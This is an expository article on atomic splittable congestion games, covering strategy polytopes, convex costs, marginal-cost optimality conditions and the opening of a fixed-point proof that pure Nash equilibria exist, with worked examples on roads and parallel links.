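# Atomic splittable congestion games: divisible player weights and the existence of Nash equilibria

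## Congestion games and what counts as an equilibrium

A congestion game is a mathematical model of people or firms who share roads, data links, machines or other facilities that become slower or more expensive as traffic increases. Each participant chooses which facilities to use to keep her own cost low, and her choice changes the others' costs. Economists, computer scientists and traffic engineers use these games to predict where a shared system will settle when nobody directs it. In an atomic splittable congestion game, a limited number of large participants each have a fixed amount of traffic to place and may divide it as they like. *Monotonicity, Uniqueness and Frank-Wolfe Dynamics in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games* (Harks, 2026) lists packet routing, road traffic and logistics among the applications.

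### Resources, weights and costs

In a simple road network, two hauliers move goods from a port to a city. Roads run from the port to towns A and B, from each town to the city, and from A to B. These five roads are the *resources*. A haulier needs a whole route rather than a single road, so the model uses *allowable sets*, which are sets of resources that a player may use together. The allowable sets here are the route through A, the route through B, and the route through A and then B.

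Suppose the first haulier has 10 truckloads a day to deliver. That is her *weight* (much of the literature says "demand"), and she has to place all of it. She sends 5 truckloads through A, 3 through B and 2 through both towns. The last two routes both end on the road from B to the city, so that road carries 3 + 2 = 5 of her truckloads. The second haulier has a weight of 4 and sends everything through B. The *load* on a road is the total that all players place on it, so the load on the road from B to the city is 5 + 4 = 9.

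Every resource has a *unit cost*, the cost per unit of weight, which depends only on the load. Say the drive from B to the city takes 20 minutes plus one minute for each truckload on the road. At a load of 9 it takes 29 minutes. The first haulier has 5 truckloads on that road, so her cost there is 5 × 29 = 145 truck-minutes. The second has 4, so her cost is 4 × 29 = 116. A player's *private cost* is the sum of such products over all the resources she uses. The situation is a game because each haulier's cost also depends on what the other sends. If the second haulier had one more truckload to send this way, the first haulier's cost would rise by 5 truck-minutes.

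In symbols, write xᵢₑ for the amount that player i places on resource e, xₑ for the load on e, and cₑ for the unit cost of e as a function of its load. The private cost of player i is then

Cᵢ(x) = Σₑ xᵢₑ · cₑ(xₑ),

where x stands for the choices of all players together. Nothing in the formula refers to roads. As Harks defines the game, any finite collection of resources will do, and each player may have her own allowable sets, just as two hauliers may start from different ports. Some versions also let the unit cost differ from player to player, since one firm may mind a delay more than another does. Harks (2026), in *Uniqueness, Proximity, and Scaling in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games*, works with costs of that kind.

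The second standard picture is simpler. Parallel links join one starting point to one destination, and each link by itself is an allowable set. No routes overlap, so the amount a player puts on a link is just the part of her weight that she sends along it. A link can be a road, a communication channel or a time slot, as Jacquot and Wan (2018) suggest in *Routing Game on Parallel Networks*. With time slots, the picture covers an electricity user who must consume a fixed amount of energy and can spread it over the day.

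The form of the unit cost depends on the application. For roads, engineers often use the US Bureau of Public Roads formulas, which are polynomials of degree 4 in the load. For data links, a common choice is the queueing delay 1/(capacity − load), which grows without bound as the load approaches the capacity. Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses (2009) mention both in *The Impact of Oligopolistic Competition in Networks*. For freight, they combine money and time into a single cost by putting a price on each unit of time that a product arrives late.

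### Pure and mixed equilibrium

A *strategy* is one player's complete decision. In the splittable game that means one particular way of dividing her weight. A *profile* lists one strategy for every player, and it is a *pure equilibrium* if no player can lower her private cost by changing her own strategy while the others keep theirs. With xᵢ for player i's strategy and x₋ᵢ for everybody else's, the condition reads

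Cᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) ≤ Cᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) for every player i and every strategy yᵢ open to her.

For example, two network operators might each have a weight of 3 to split between two parallel links. The first link has a unit cost equal to its load, and the second has a unit cost equal to its load plus 3. If both operators put everything on the first link, its load is 6 and each operator's total cost is 3 × 6 = 18. This is not an equilibrium, because either operator, acting alone, could reduce her cost to 13.5 by moving half of her weight to the second link. If each operator instead puts 2 units on the first link and 1 on the second, the loads are 4 and 2, the unit costs are 4 and 5, and each operator's total cost is 2 × 4 + 1 × 5 = 13. An operator who alone changes her amount on the first link from 2 to some other number a has a total cost of 13 + 2(a − 2)², which is more than 13, so this profile is a pure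 equilibrium.

Each operator leaves a unit on the more expensive link, which a small user would not do. But these operators are large, and Cominetti and colleagues point out that a large shipper can gain by sending some of her goods along a more expensive route, because this relieves a bottleneck that the rest of her goods must pass through.

An equilibrium means only that no player can gain by moving alone, so it is not necessarily the best outcome the players could reach together. A single manager controlling both weights would put 3.75 units on the first link and 2.25 on the second, reducing the joint bill from 26 to 25.875. If the two operators split each link's load evenly, both would be slightly better off than at equilibrium. Neither would keep to this arrangement, because each could save a little more by shifting some weight back to the first link.

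Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, considered games in which every player has finitely many pure strategies and can randomise among them. He defined a *mixed strategy* as an assignment of a probability to each of a player's pure strategies. In a *mixed equilibrium*, no player can improve her expected result by changing only her own probabilities. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one mixed equilibrium.

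The theorem does not guarantee a pure equilibrium, and some finite games have none. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin; one player wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. Whatever the coins show, the loser would have won by showing the other side, so the game has no pure equilibrium. Its only equilibrium is mixed, with each player showing heads with probability 1/2.

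Every pure equilibrium is also a mixed equilibrium in which each player chooses a single strategy with probability one. The converse fails, as matching pennies shows, so pure equilibrium is formally the stronger concept. It also gives a more useful prediction. A traffic engineer can use a pure equilibrium to predict how much traffic each road will carry, but a mixed equilibrium gives her only the probabilities of different traffic patterns. Cominetti and colleagues explain pure equilibrium in terms of regret: no player regrets her choice after seeing what the others did. In a mixed equilibrium, a player may well regret her choice once the strategies have been drawn.

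A player in a mixed equilibrium also has no motive of her own to use the exact probabilities it prescribes. Nash showed that she gives positive probability only to pure strategies that are optimal against what the others are doing. These strategies are therefore equally good for her, and she would lose nothing by mixing them in other proportions. The exact probabilities matter only because they keep the other players from wanting to change strategy.

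Harks and Klimm (2012), in *On the Existence of Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games*, call the use of mixed equilibria "often unrealistic in practice". This seems right for a freight firm that books its ships under contract. It is less clear for players who meet repeatedly, because one can then read the probabilities as long-run frequencies rather than deliberate randomization. Even then, a mixed equilibrium gives a less precise forecast for any particular day than a pure one does.

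A player who divides her weight is playing a pure strategy, not randomising. The operator who puts 2 of her 3 units on the first link does so with certainty. She can put any amount between 0 and 3 on that link, so she has infinitely many pure strategies. Nash's theorem for finite games therefore does not apply to her game, and showing whether it has an equilibrium requires a separate argument.

### Three kinds of player

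Congestion models differ most in how large they assume players are and how freely players can divide their weight. In an *atomic* game, there are finitely many players, each large enough to affect the loads. Jacquot and Wan sort the literature into three main categories.

| Kind of player | What she decides |
|---|---|
| Atomic unsplittable | She is one of finitely many players and puts her whole weight on a single allowable set. |
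| Atomic splittable | She is one of finitely many players and divides her weight among her allowable sets in any proportions. |
| One of a continuum of negligible users | She is too small to change any load by herself and takes whatever is cheapest for her. |

The typical splittable player is a freight firm. Cominetti and colleagues describe companies that must ship a given quantity of goods between two places and buy much of the transport from others. A resource in their model might be the sea passage from Hong Kong to New York through the Panama Canal, a landing at Atlanta airport, or a truck leased from San Francisco to Denver. When many firms want the same airport, landing fees rise and service slows. A firm that ships a great deal has to consider how much it adds to this congestion, and it can usually send different shipments by different routes.

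Network operators that split their traffic over several links are in much the same position, as is any group of small users who let someone coordinate them. In Wan (2012), *Coalitions in nonatomic network congestion games*, a coordinator assigns each commuter in a group to a road so as to keep the group's total cost low, and the group then acts as a single player with a divisible weight.

The same firm on the same network can be a splittable or an unsplittable player, because divisibility depends on the rules the firm operates under as much as on the goods. Some freight companies require a shipment to travel by one route to reduce the risk of losing or misplacing items. In telecommunications, the protocol determines whether traffic has to stay together.

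### Where the model came from

The economist Robert Rosenthal introduced congestion games in 1973. In his games, every player has a weight of one and picks a single set of resources. The cost of a resource depends on how many players have picked it. Rosenthal proved that such a game always has a pure equilibrium. Later writers gave players different weights, so that heavier players add more to the load.

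Divisible weights entered the literature through transport research. Alain Haurie and Patrice Marcotte studied a congested transport network in an August 1983 report, *On the Relationship Between Nash-Cournot and Wardrop Equilibria*, which the journal *Networks* published in 1985. Each player is responsible for the traffic between one origin and one destination. Their players face demand functions at their destinations, whereas players in the model described above have fixed weights. Haurie and Marcotte stated conditions under which an equilibrium exists and is unique, and asked how it relates to the equilibrium traffic engineers already knew, in which there are many small users.

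The communication engineers Ariel Orda, Raphael Rom and Nahum Shimkin (1993) came to the model through computer networks. In *Competitive Routing in Multiuser Communication Networks*, they observed that older networks had one administration and one objective, but that this changed once separately run networks joined together and began to share equipment. Each user in their model has traffic arriving at a known average rate and decides what fraction of it to send over each of several parallel links. In the form they treat as typical, a user's cost on a link is her own flow there times the link's cost per unit of flow, which is the private cost defined above.

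Wan credits Haurie and Marcotte with the first work on atomic splittable congestion games, while Cominetti and colleagues credit Orda, Rom and Shimkin. Haurie and Marcotte published a decade earlier. Orda and colleagues wrote that the user in transport research controls only a tiny portion of the flow, such as one car on a road, so they may not have known of the earlier work. But the version with fixed weights and parallel links is recognisably that of Orda and colleagues.

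They also raise three questions about any such system: whether a stable point exists, whether it is unique, and whether the players would reach it. Existence comes first, and it is not guaranteed. In Rosenthal's games, where each player has one unit, a pure equilibrium always exists. If players have unequal weights that they cannot split, there may be none, as Harks and Klimm explain. The hauliers and operators in the examples above also have unequal or large weights, but they can split them. The question for these games is when a pure equilibrium must exist.

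## The set of ways to divide a weight

Whether a pure equilibrium must exist depends partly on each player's set of strategies. A splittable player has infinitely many strategies, which form a simple geometric shape. The existence proof needs only a few facts about this shape.

### From divisions to loads

Write w for the weight of player i and y(S) for the amount she puts on the allowable set S. No amount may be negative, and together they must use up the weight:

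y(S) ≥ 0 for every S, and Σ y(S) = w.

Harks and Timmermans (2018), in *Uniqueness of Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games*, define a strategy in this way. The haulier with 10 truckloads and three routes chooses three numbers that add up to 10, such as (5, 3, 2). All such triples together form a flat triangle in three-dimensional space. At its corners, (10, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10), she sends everything by one route. With two allowable sets the shape would be a line segment, and with four a solid tetrahedron. Mathematicians call every shape in this family a *simplex*. (A player's mixed strategies in a finite game form one too.)

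Congestion arises on single roads, however, so the second step is to work out how much she puts on each resource. This is the sum of the amounts on all the allowable sets that contain it:

xᵢₑ = Σ y(S), summed over the allowable sets S that contain e.

Two of the haulier's routes use the road from the port to A, so it carries 5 + 2 = 7 of her truckloads. She also sends 3 from the port to B, 2 from A to B, 5 from A to the city and 5 from B to the city. Listed in that order, these amounts form her *load vector*, (7, 3, 2, 5, 5).

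Each allowable set has a load vector of its own, with a 1 for every resource in the set and a 0 for every other. Call it 1ₛ. The route through A is (1, 0, 0, 1, 0), the route through B is (0, 1, 0, 0, 1), and the route through both towns is (1, 0, 1, 0, 1). Five times the first plus three times the second plus twice the third gives (7, 3, 2, 5, 5) again. In general,

xᵢ = Σ y(S) · 1ₛ = w · Σ (y(S)/w) · 1ₛ.

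The fractions y(S)/w are the shares of player i's weight that go to the different sets, so they are nonnegative and add up to 1. An average of points weighted by such shares is a *convex combination*, and the set of all convex combinations of some points is their *convex hull*. For the three corners of a triangle, the convex hull is the filled triangle. The set of load vectors that player i can produce is therefore w times the convex hull of the 0–1 vectors of her allowable sets. *Local smoothness and the price of anarchy in splittable congestion games* (Roughgarden and Schoppmann, 2015) describes the splittable game in the same terms, with each player choosing a convex combination of subsets of resources.

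The convex hull of finitely many points is a *polytope*, and this one is the player's *strategy polytope*. The allowable sets don't have to be routes. Harks and Timmermans also mention trees and tours. For example, a broadcaster that has to reach every town could divide its traffic among several trees of links.

### Four properties of the polytope

The existence proof relies on a fixed-point theorem, which needs each strategy set to be nonempty, bounded, closed and convex. All four properties follow from the construction.

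The polytope is nonempty if the player has at least one allowable set, because she can put her whole weight on that set. It is also bounded. Each coordinate is the amount on one resource, which is a sum of some of the y(S). Since the y(S) are nonnegative and total w, every coordinate lies between 0 and w.

To show convexity, take two load vectors x and x′ that come from the divisions y and y′, and a number t between 0 and 1. The mixture (1 − t)y + ty′ has no negative entries, and its entries add up to (1 − t)w + tw = w, so it is also a division of the weight. Its load vector is (1 − t)x + tx′, because loads are sums of the y(S). The player can therefore choose any point on the segment between x and x′. For example, a haulier who can send everything through A or everything through B can also send 70% through A and 30% through B.

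A set is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points. Suppose a sequence of load vectors in the polytope converges to x. Each load vector comes from at least one division. These divisions all lie in a simplex, which is bounded, so some subsequence of them converges to a limit y. The entries of y are nonnegative and add up to w, so y is also a division. Since loads vary continuously with the division, y produces x. So x belongs to the polytope, and the polytope is closed. A set in finite dimensions that is closed and bounded is *compact*.

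These properties also hold under many extra rules. If a contract limited the haulier to 6 truckloads through A, her polytope would be smaller but still compact and convex. Harks therefore starts from any nonempty, compact, convex set of load vectors for each player, and treats divisions over allowable sets as one case.

### Parallel links, and the player who cannot split

The polytope is easiest to picture on parallel links, where the load vector is the same as the division. A network operator with a weight of 3 and two links chooses a point on the segment from (3, 0) to (0, 3). The equilibrium strategy in the earlier example, (2, 1), is a third of the way along this segment.

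With three links, she chooses a point in the triangle with corners (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3). Along each side of the triangle she leaves one link unused, and in the interior she uses all three. The even split (1, 1, 1) is the centre. The triangle is two-dimensional, although its points have three coordinates, because any two amounts determine the third. Each further link adds one dimension.

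An unsplittable player with the same weight and links can choose only the corners of the set. *Internalization of Social Cost in Congestion Games* (Milchtaich, 2021) defines such a player's strategies as a finite set of vectors in which every entry is either the player's full weight or 0. With a weight of 3 and two links, these are (3, 0) and (0, 3). Without the ability to split the weight, the haulier would have three options instead of a triangle of them.

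Like the polytope, this set of isolated points is nonempty, closed and bounded. It lacks only convexity (unless the player has a single option), because it does not contain the midpoint between two corners. This also changes how a player can respond to the others. If another operator moves a little traffic onto the first link, a splittable player can shift a little of her own away, while an unsplittable player must move all of her traffic or none of it.

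### Different divisions with the same loads

On the haulier's network, one can work out the division from the loads, because each route has a road that the other two do not use. On other networks, this is often impossible. Suppose a player with a weight of 1 takes road a or b from her start to a junction, then road c or d to her destination. Her allowable sets are {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c} and {b, d}.

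| Division | {a, c} | {a, d} | {b, c} | {b, d} | Load on each of a, b, c, d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half on the first and last | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Half on the middle two | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| A quarter on each | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

All three divisions put half a unit on every road, and so does every division of the form (t, 1/2 − t, 1/2 − t, t) with t between 0 and 1/2. Since there are four allowable sets, the divisions form a tetrahedron. The load vectors form only a square, because they are determined by two numbers, the share of the weight that takes a rather than b and the share that takes c rather than d. The square is the projection of the tetrahedron along the line joining the midpoints of two opposite edges, and divisions have the same loads when they lie on a common line parallel to that one.

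A player's division y affects costs only through the amounts xᵢₑ it places on the resources. A unit sent along S costs the sum of the unit costs of the resources in S, so the player pays y(S) times that sum for each S. Grouped by resource, these terms multiply the unit cost of e by the sum of y(S) over all sets S that contain e, which is xᵢₑ. The total is therefore Σ xᵢₑ · cₑ(xₑ), the private cost defined earlier. Her choice enters the other players' costs only through the total loads. Jacquot and Wan point out that this makes the game on parallel links an *aggregative game*, in which the others matter to a player only through their combined effect.

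One can therefore treat the load vector as the strategy and ignore which division produced it. Harks and Timmermans count two equilibria as different only if some player puts a different amount on some resource, so the three divisions in the table would count as one strategy.

The argument assumes that each cost belongs to a single resource. If there were a toll for turning from a into c at the junction, the divisions in the table would no longer cost the same. Treating the turn as a separate resource and adding it to the set {a, c} solves this problem, because the divisions then put different loads on the turn.

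### Flows on a network

Loads also give a shorter description than routes. With ten pairs of roads in a row instead of two, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 routes but only 20 roads. In *Complexity and Parametric Computation of Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games*, Klimm and Warode (2018) have in mind players such as navigation services and ride-sharing platforms that control a large part of a city's traffic, and nobody could list every route through a city.

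Klimm and Warode therefore describe a strategy directly as a *flow*, meaning a nonnegative amount on each road that satisfies one equation at each junction:

(amount leaving) − (amount arriving) = w at the origin, −w at the destination, and 0 everywhere else.

For the haulier, 7 + 3 = 10 truckloads leave the port. At A, 7 arrive and 5 + 2 = 7 leave. At B, 3 + 2 = 5 arrive and 5 leave. The city receives 5 + 5 = 10. Orda and colleagues note that a user can also make the decision in this form, by choosing at each node how much of the incoming traffic to send along each outgoing link.

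Every division among routes gives a flow. Conversely, every flow is a sum of flows along routes and possibly some loops. A walk that starts at the origin and follows roads carrying flow either reaches the destination or returns to a junction it has already passed, because what enters an intermediate junction must leave it. Removing as much flow as possible from that route or loop empties at least one road, so repeating these steps gives the sum after finitely many removals.

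If there were also a road back from B to A, the haulier could send a thousand extra truckloads around the loop between the two towns and still satisfy every equation. Such a *circulation* delivers nothing, but the equations don't limit its size, so the set of flows would be unbounded. Harks caps the player's amount on each road at her weight and remarks that these upper bounds "only ensure compactness". Small circulations remain possible under the cap, so the set is somewhat larger than the strategy polytope. The equilibria are the same if all unit costs are positive, because a player always saves by cancelling a circulation. On a network without directed loops, the set of flows equals the strategy polytope.

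### Polymatroid base polytopes

Another description starts from limits on groups of resources. For every set U of resources, let ρ(U) be the most that the player may put on U in total. The function ρ must satisfy three conditions:

- ρ(∅) = 0.
- If U is contained in V, then ρ(U) ≤ ρ(V).
- ρ(U) + ρ(V) ≥ ρ(U ∪ V) + ρ(U ∩ V) for all U and V.

The last condition, *submodularity*, is a form of diminishing returns. Adding a new resource to a set raises the set's limit by no more than adding it to a smaller set inside it. The resources together with ρ form a *polymatroid*. Its *base polytope* consists of all nonnegative load vectors that stay within every limit and whose loads add up to exactly ρ(E), where E is the set of all resources.

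A company with 6 terabytes of files keeps each file on two of three servers, so its allowable sets are the three pairs of servers. If it puts 3 terabytes on servers 1 and 2, 2 on servers 1 and 3, and 1 on servers 2 and 3, the loads are 5, 4 and 3. The total is always 12 because the company stores every file twice, and no server holds more than 6. The company can also produce any three loads between 0 and 6 that add up to 12, by putting on each pair of servers 6 terabytes minus the third server's load. The strategy polytope is therefore a base polytope, with ρ equal to 6 for one server and 12 for two or three.

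Harks and Timmermans show that this works whenever the allowable sets are the bases of a *matroid*. Such sets all have the same size. They also have an exchange property: any resource in one set that a second set lacks can be replaced by some resource from the second to give another allowable set. The pairs of servers meet both conditions, but the haulier's routes fail the first, since two of them have two roads and the third has three.

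Base polytopes also cover cases that do not come from dividing one weight among allowable sets. If server 1 accepted at most 4 terabytes from the company, the limit would fall to 4 for server 1 alone and to 10 for server 1 combined with either other server. The polytope would then have a corner at (4, 6, 2), which puts a different amount on each server.

The four properties hold here as well. The limits are finitely many inequalities that allow equality, so the set is closed and convex, and the limits on single resources keep it bounded. To show that it is nonempty, Harks takes the resources in any order and assigns each the amount by which it raises ρ when added to those before it. With the new limit and the order 1, 2, 3, the amounts are 4, 10 − 4 = 6 and 12 − 10 = 2, which give the corner just mentioned. Every corner of a base polytope comes from some order in this way.

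### All players together

As Orda and colleagues note, the constraints on each player's flows do not depend on the other players' flows, so every combination of strategies is possible. The joint strategy space is therefore the product of the individual strategy sets. For two operators with a weight of 3 each and two parallel links, it is a square whose coordinates are the amounts, from 0 to 3, that the two operators put on the first link. The operators' equilibrium is the point (2, 2). A product of finitely many nonempty, compact, convex sets also has these three properties.

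With a hard limit on a shared link, the set of joint strategies would no longer be a product of the players' individual sets. If the first link could hold no more than 5 units, an operator could put all 3 of her units there only when the other put at most 2, and the square would lose a corner. Orda and colleagues avoid this by building capacity into the costs, which rise continuously to infinity as a link fills up. Players can still overload a link, but at infinite cost. They also assume that, whenever some users have infinite costs, at least one of them can make her own cost finite by rerouting alone. For parallel links with fixed capacities, this means that the links' total capacity must exceed the players' combined weight.

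## What a player pays, and why convex increasing costs matter

The existence proof also requires each player's private cost to be a *convex* function of her own strategy when the other players' strategies are fixed. A function is convex if its graph never rises above the line segment joining any two of its points.

If a player's cost is convex and two strategies both minimise it, any weighted average of the two also minimises it. Her best replies therefore form a convex set, as the fixed-point theorem requires. Convexity also makes best replies easier to recognise, because if no small shift of weight lowers her cost, no large shift does either.

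### The cost on one resource

On a single resource, let q be the player's own amount and r the load that all the others place there. She pays q · c(q + r), and r is a constant as far as her decision goes. If c is twice differentiable, the product rule gives

first derivative: c(q + r) + q · c′(q + r)

second derivative: 2c′(q + r) + q · c″(q + r).

Her cost on the resource is convex in q when its second derivative is never negative. This holds whenever c is nondecreasing and convex, because then c′ ≥ 0 and c″ ≥ 0, and q cannot be negative.

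Her private cost is the sum of these terms over all resources. A sum of convex functions is convex, so her private cost is convex on her strategy polytope. If c is also strictly increasing, the first derivative of each term strictly increases with q, as Harks notes in his work on polymatroids. Then only one load vector can be optimal against given strategies of the other players.

The polynomials that engineers use for roads are convex and increasing, and so is the queueing delay 1/(C − x), where x is the load and C is the capacity. Harks and Timmermans describe companies that send data packets to servers, which process packets in order of arrival. Packets arrive at random and take random times to process, and C is the average rate at which a busy server processes them. The delay's first derivative, 1/(C − x)², and second derivative, 2/(C − x)³, are both positive when the load is below capacity.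 With C = 10, the average delay is 0.2 at a load of 5 and 1 at a load of 9.

### A weaker condition

A player's private cost can be convex even when the unit cost c rises steeply at first and then flattens out, so that c″ is negative. In his paper on Frank-Wolfe dynamics, Harks assumes only that c is nondecreasing and that x · c(x) is convex. This product is the cost to a player who uses the resource alone, and its second derivative is 2c′(x) + x · c″(x).

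This seems to cover only a player whose own amount equals the load. To see why it covers everyone else, fix the load at s and let the player's share q of it vary from 0 to s. The second derivative of her cost is then

2c′(s) + q · c″(s),

which is a straight line in q. At q = 0 it equals 2c′(s), which is not negative because c is nondecreasing. At q = s it equals 2c′(s) + s · c″(s), which is not negative because x · c(x) is convex. A straight line that is not negative at either end is not negative anywhere in between.

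The logarithm c(x) = log(1 + x) is concave and meets the condition. Since c′(s) = 1/(1 + s) and c″(s) = −1/(1 + s)², the second derivative of the private cost is (2 + 2s − q)/(1 + s)², which is positive because q is at most s. At a load of 4, the second derivative is close to 0.4 for a player with almost nothing on the resource and 0.24 for a player alone on it. Some increasing concave costs fail the condition. With c(x) = 1 − e⁻ˣ, the second derivative of x · c(x) is (2 − x)e⁻ˣ, which is negative at loads above 2.

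*PPAD-membership for Problems with Exact Rational Solutions* (2023) states that convexity of x · c(x) does not in general make a player's cost convex unless c is also nondecreasing. For example, users of a machine might share a fixed fee of 1 in proportion to their use. The unit cost is then 1/x, and x · c(x) equals 1 at every positive load, which is convex. But a player who uses q while the others use r pays q/(q + r), which is concave in q. This can happen only if the unit cost grows without bound as the load approaches zero. If c is continuous at zero, x · c(x) is a convex curve starting at the origin. The line from the origin to the curve's point at x has slope c(x), and convexity means this slope never falls as x grows, so c is nondecreasing.

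### What a large player counts

The first derivative, c + q · c′, is the player's *marginal cost*. If she adds a small unit of traffic, she pays c for that unit and c′ more for each of the q units she already has there. The other players together pay r · c′ more, so the total cost to all players rises by c + (q + r) · c′. A player therefore takes into account the congestion she causes herself but not the congestion she causes others.

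With the queueing delay, a player's marginal cost is 1/(C − x) + q/(C − x)². At a capacity of 10 and a load of 9, a tiny user's marginal cost is roughly the delay itself, which is 1, while a user responsible for all 9 units has a marginal cost of 10.

Economists have studied this term at airports. In *The Economics of Airport Congestion*, Brueckner models two airlines that share a crowded airport and choose how many flights to run. Each airline considers the delays that an extra flight causes to its own flights, but not to its rival's. A toll equal to the cost of the rival's delays would correct this. An airline with 70% of the flights would pay for 30% of the congestion damage each of its flights causes, while its rival would pay for 70%. Brueckner calls lower tolls for larger airlines "a political non-starter".

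Researchers disagree about whether airlines take into account the delays they cause their own flights. Brueckner reports that his 2002 study and Mayer and Sinai's 2003 study found shorter delays at airports where a few carriers dominate, after controlling for the number of flights, as one would expect if large carriers did so. Daniel and Harback (2008) instead compared hourly flight patterns at hub airports with a simulation and found peaks too sharp for such behaviour. In a model that fits their view, a dominant airline expects small competitors to respond to its schedule, so it gains little by thinning out its own flights. An equilibrium of a congestion game excludes such expectations because each player takes the others' loads as fixed. The disagreement therefore concerns this assumption as well as the term q · c′.

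In a game with fixed weights, the term affects where players send their traffic, not how much they send. Orda and colleagues give an example with two links of capacity 201 and 100, where the unit cost on a link with capacity C and load x is x + 1/(C − x). One user has weight 9.53 and the other has weight 290. In equilibrium, the small user sends everything over the second link, where the unit cost is about 102. The large user puts about 200 of her 290 units on the first link, although the unit cost there is about 201, because the unit cost on the almost full second link rises nearly three times as fast with load. Her marginal cost is about 600 on both links. As Orda and colleagues put it, users with low demand look for links with small delay, and users with high demand look for links with small delay derivatives.

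### When a division is optimal

A player who sends slightly more along an allowable set S adds to her amount on every resource in S. Her marginal cost for the set is therefore

L(S) = Σ [cₑ(xₑ) + xᵢₑ · cₑ′(xₑ)], summed over the resources e in S.

Bhaskar and Lolakapuri (2018), in *Equilibrium Computation in Atomic Splittable Routing Games with Convex Cost Functions*, use this quantity to describe equilibria on networks. If a player moves a small amount ε from S to another set T, her cost changes by about ε · (L(T) − L(S)). At an optimum no such move lowers her cost, so there is a number λ such that

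- L(S) = λ for every set S that she uses;
- L(T) ≥ λ for every allowable set T that she leaves unused.

When the private cost is convex, these conditions are sufficient as well as necessary, so a profile is an equilibrium exactly when every player meets them, each with her own λ. On parallel links, this means that each player's marginal cost is the same on all the links she uses and at least as high on the others.

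The same test has a second form, which does not mention allowable sets. Write μᵢₑ for player i's marginal cost on resource e at the current profile x. Her strategy xᵢ is a best reply if and only if

Σₑ μᵢₑ · (yᵢₑ − xᵢₑ) ≥ 0 for every strategy yᵢ open to her.

This is a *variational inequality*. It means that if every resource had a fixed price equal to the player's current marginal cost, no other strategy would be cheaper than her present one. At fixed prices, the cheapest strategies put all the weight on the sets with the lowest total price, so the inequality agrees with the conditions on L(S).

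The graph of a convex function never falls below its tangents, so switching from xᵢ to yᵢ raises player i's cost by at least the sum on the left. If that sum is never negative, no switch lowers her cost. Conversely, if the sum is negative for some yᵢ, her cost falls when she takes a short enough step from xᵢ towards yᵢ, and she can take that step because her strategy set is convex.

Harks adds up the players' inequalities to get a single one for the whole profile. This inequality still implies each player's own, because one can choose a y that differs from x in only that player's strategy. Equilibrium has been described this way since the model was introduced; Wan notes that Haurie and Marcotte already used a variational inequality.

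The inequality requires only a convex set of strategies, so it also applies to polymatroid base polytopes. Harks and Timmermans state the resulting condition in terms of small exchanges. If a company stores files on server 1 and could move a little of that load to server 2, its marginal cost on server 1 must be no higher than on server 2.

Comparing all routes would be impractical on a large network, so Klimm and Warode attach a number π(v) to each junction v for each player. For a road from v to w, the difference π(w) − π(v) must equal the player's marginal cost on the road if she uses it, and must not exceed that cost if she doesn't. If π is 0 at her origin, its value at any junction her traffic reaches is the lowest total marginal cost of getting there.

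All of this still holds if players have different unit costs on the same resource, since each step concerns one player at a time. Klimm and Warode study costs of the form a · x + b, where a and b may depend on both the player and the resource. Player i's marginal cost is a · (x + xᵢ) + b, with her own a and b.

### Two players and two links

A small example shows how the conditions work. Links a and b run in parallel, with unit costs c_a(x) = x and c_b(x) = x + 1. Player 1 has weight 1 and player 2 has weight 2. Let a₁ and a₂ be the amounts they put on link a, which leaves 1 − a₁ and 2 − a₂ for link b. The load is a₁ + a₂ on link a and 3 − a₁ − a₂ on link b.

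Both unit costs rise by 1 for each unit of load, so c′ = 1 and a player's marginal cost on a link is the unit cost plus her own load there. On link b, player 1's marginal cost is (4 − a₁ − a₂) + (1 − a₁).

| | Marginal cost on link a | Marginal cost on link b |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 2a₁ + a₂ | 5 − 2a₁ − a₂ |
| Player 2 | a₁ + 2a₂ | 6 − a₁ − 2a₂ |

If player 1 uses both links, her two marginal costs must be equal. Setting 2a₁ + a₂ = 5 − 2a₁ − a₂ gives her best reply,

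a₁ = (5 − 2a₂)/4, capped at 1.

The cap is necessary because player 1 has only one unit to place, and it takes effect when a₂ is below 1/2. If player 2 puts nothing on link a, the formula gives 5/4, so player 1 puts her whole unit there. Her marginal cost is then 2 on link a and 3 on link b. The conditions allow the higher marginal cost on link b because she doesn't use it.

For player 2, setting a₁ + 2a₂ = 6 − a₁ − 2a₂ gives

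a₂ = (3 − a₁)/2.

This lies between 1 and 3/2 because a₁ lies between 0 and 1. Player 2 therefore uses both links whatever player 1 does, and her formula needs no cap.

Suppose that each player puts one unit on link a, and player 2's other unit is alone on link b. The unit cost is then 2 on both links, so a negligible user would have no reason to move. Player 1's marginal cost, however, is 3 on link a and only 2 on link b, and her best reply to a₂ = 1 is a₁ = 3/4. When she moves a quarter of a unit to link b, the unit cost falls to 1.75 on link a and rises to 2.25 on link b. The quarter she moved costs her more, but the three quarters she left on link a cost her less, and her total cost falls from 2 to 0.75 × 1.75 + 0.25 × 2.25 = 1.875.

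Player 2 has no reason to move at first, since her best reply to a₁ = 1 is a₂ = 1. After player 1 moves, player 2's best reply becomes (3 − 3/4)/2 = 9/8, so she shifts an eighth of a unit onto link a. Each player's best reply changes gradually with the other's choice, and an equilibrium is a pair (a₁, a₂) that satisfies both best-reply formulas.

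## Why an equilibrium exists: the proof by Kakutani's theorem

In the two-link example, the best-reply formulas turn any pair (a₁, a₂) into a new pair made up of each player's best reply to the other's old amount. An equilibrium is a pair that this operation leaves unchanged, that is, a *fixed point* of the operation. The existence proof shows that the best replies of any splittable game have a fixed point.

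### Brouwer's theorem

L. E. J. Brouwer proved the basic fixed-point theorem around 1911. Let S be a nonempty, compact, convex set in a finite-dimensional space, and let f be a continuous function from S to itself. Then f(x) = x for at least one x in S.

The proof is short in one dimension but much longer in higher dimensions. If f is a continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself, then f(x) − x is at least 0 at x = 0 and at most 0 at x = 1. By the intermediate value theorem, f(x) − x equals 0 for some x in the interval, so f(x) = x there. Geometrically, the graph of f must meet the diagonal of the unit square.

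The theorem can fail if S is not convex, not bounded, or not closed. A quarter turn of a ring, which is not convex, moves every point. The function x + 1 has no fixed point on the real line, which is unbounded. The function x/2 has no fixed point on the interval from 0 to 1 with 0 left out, which is not closed.

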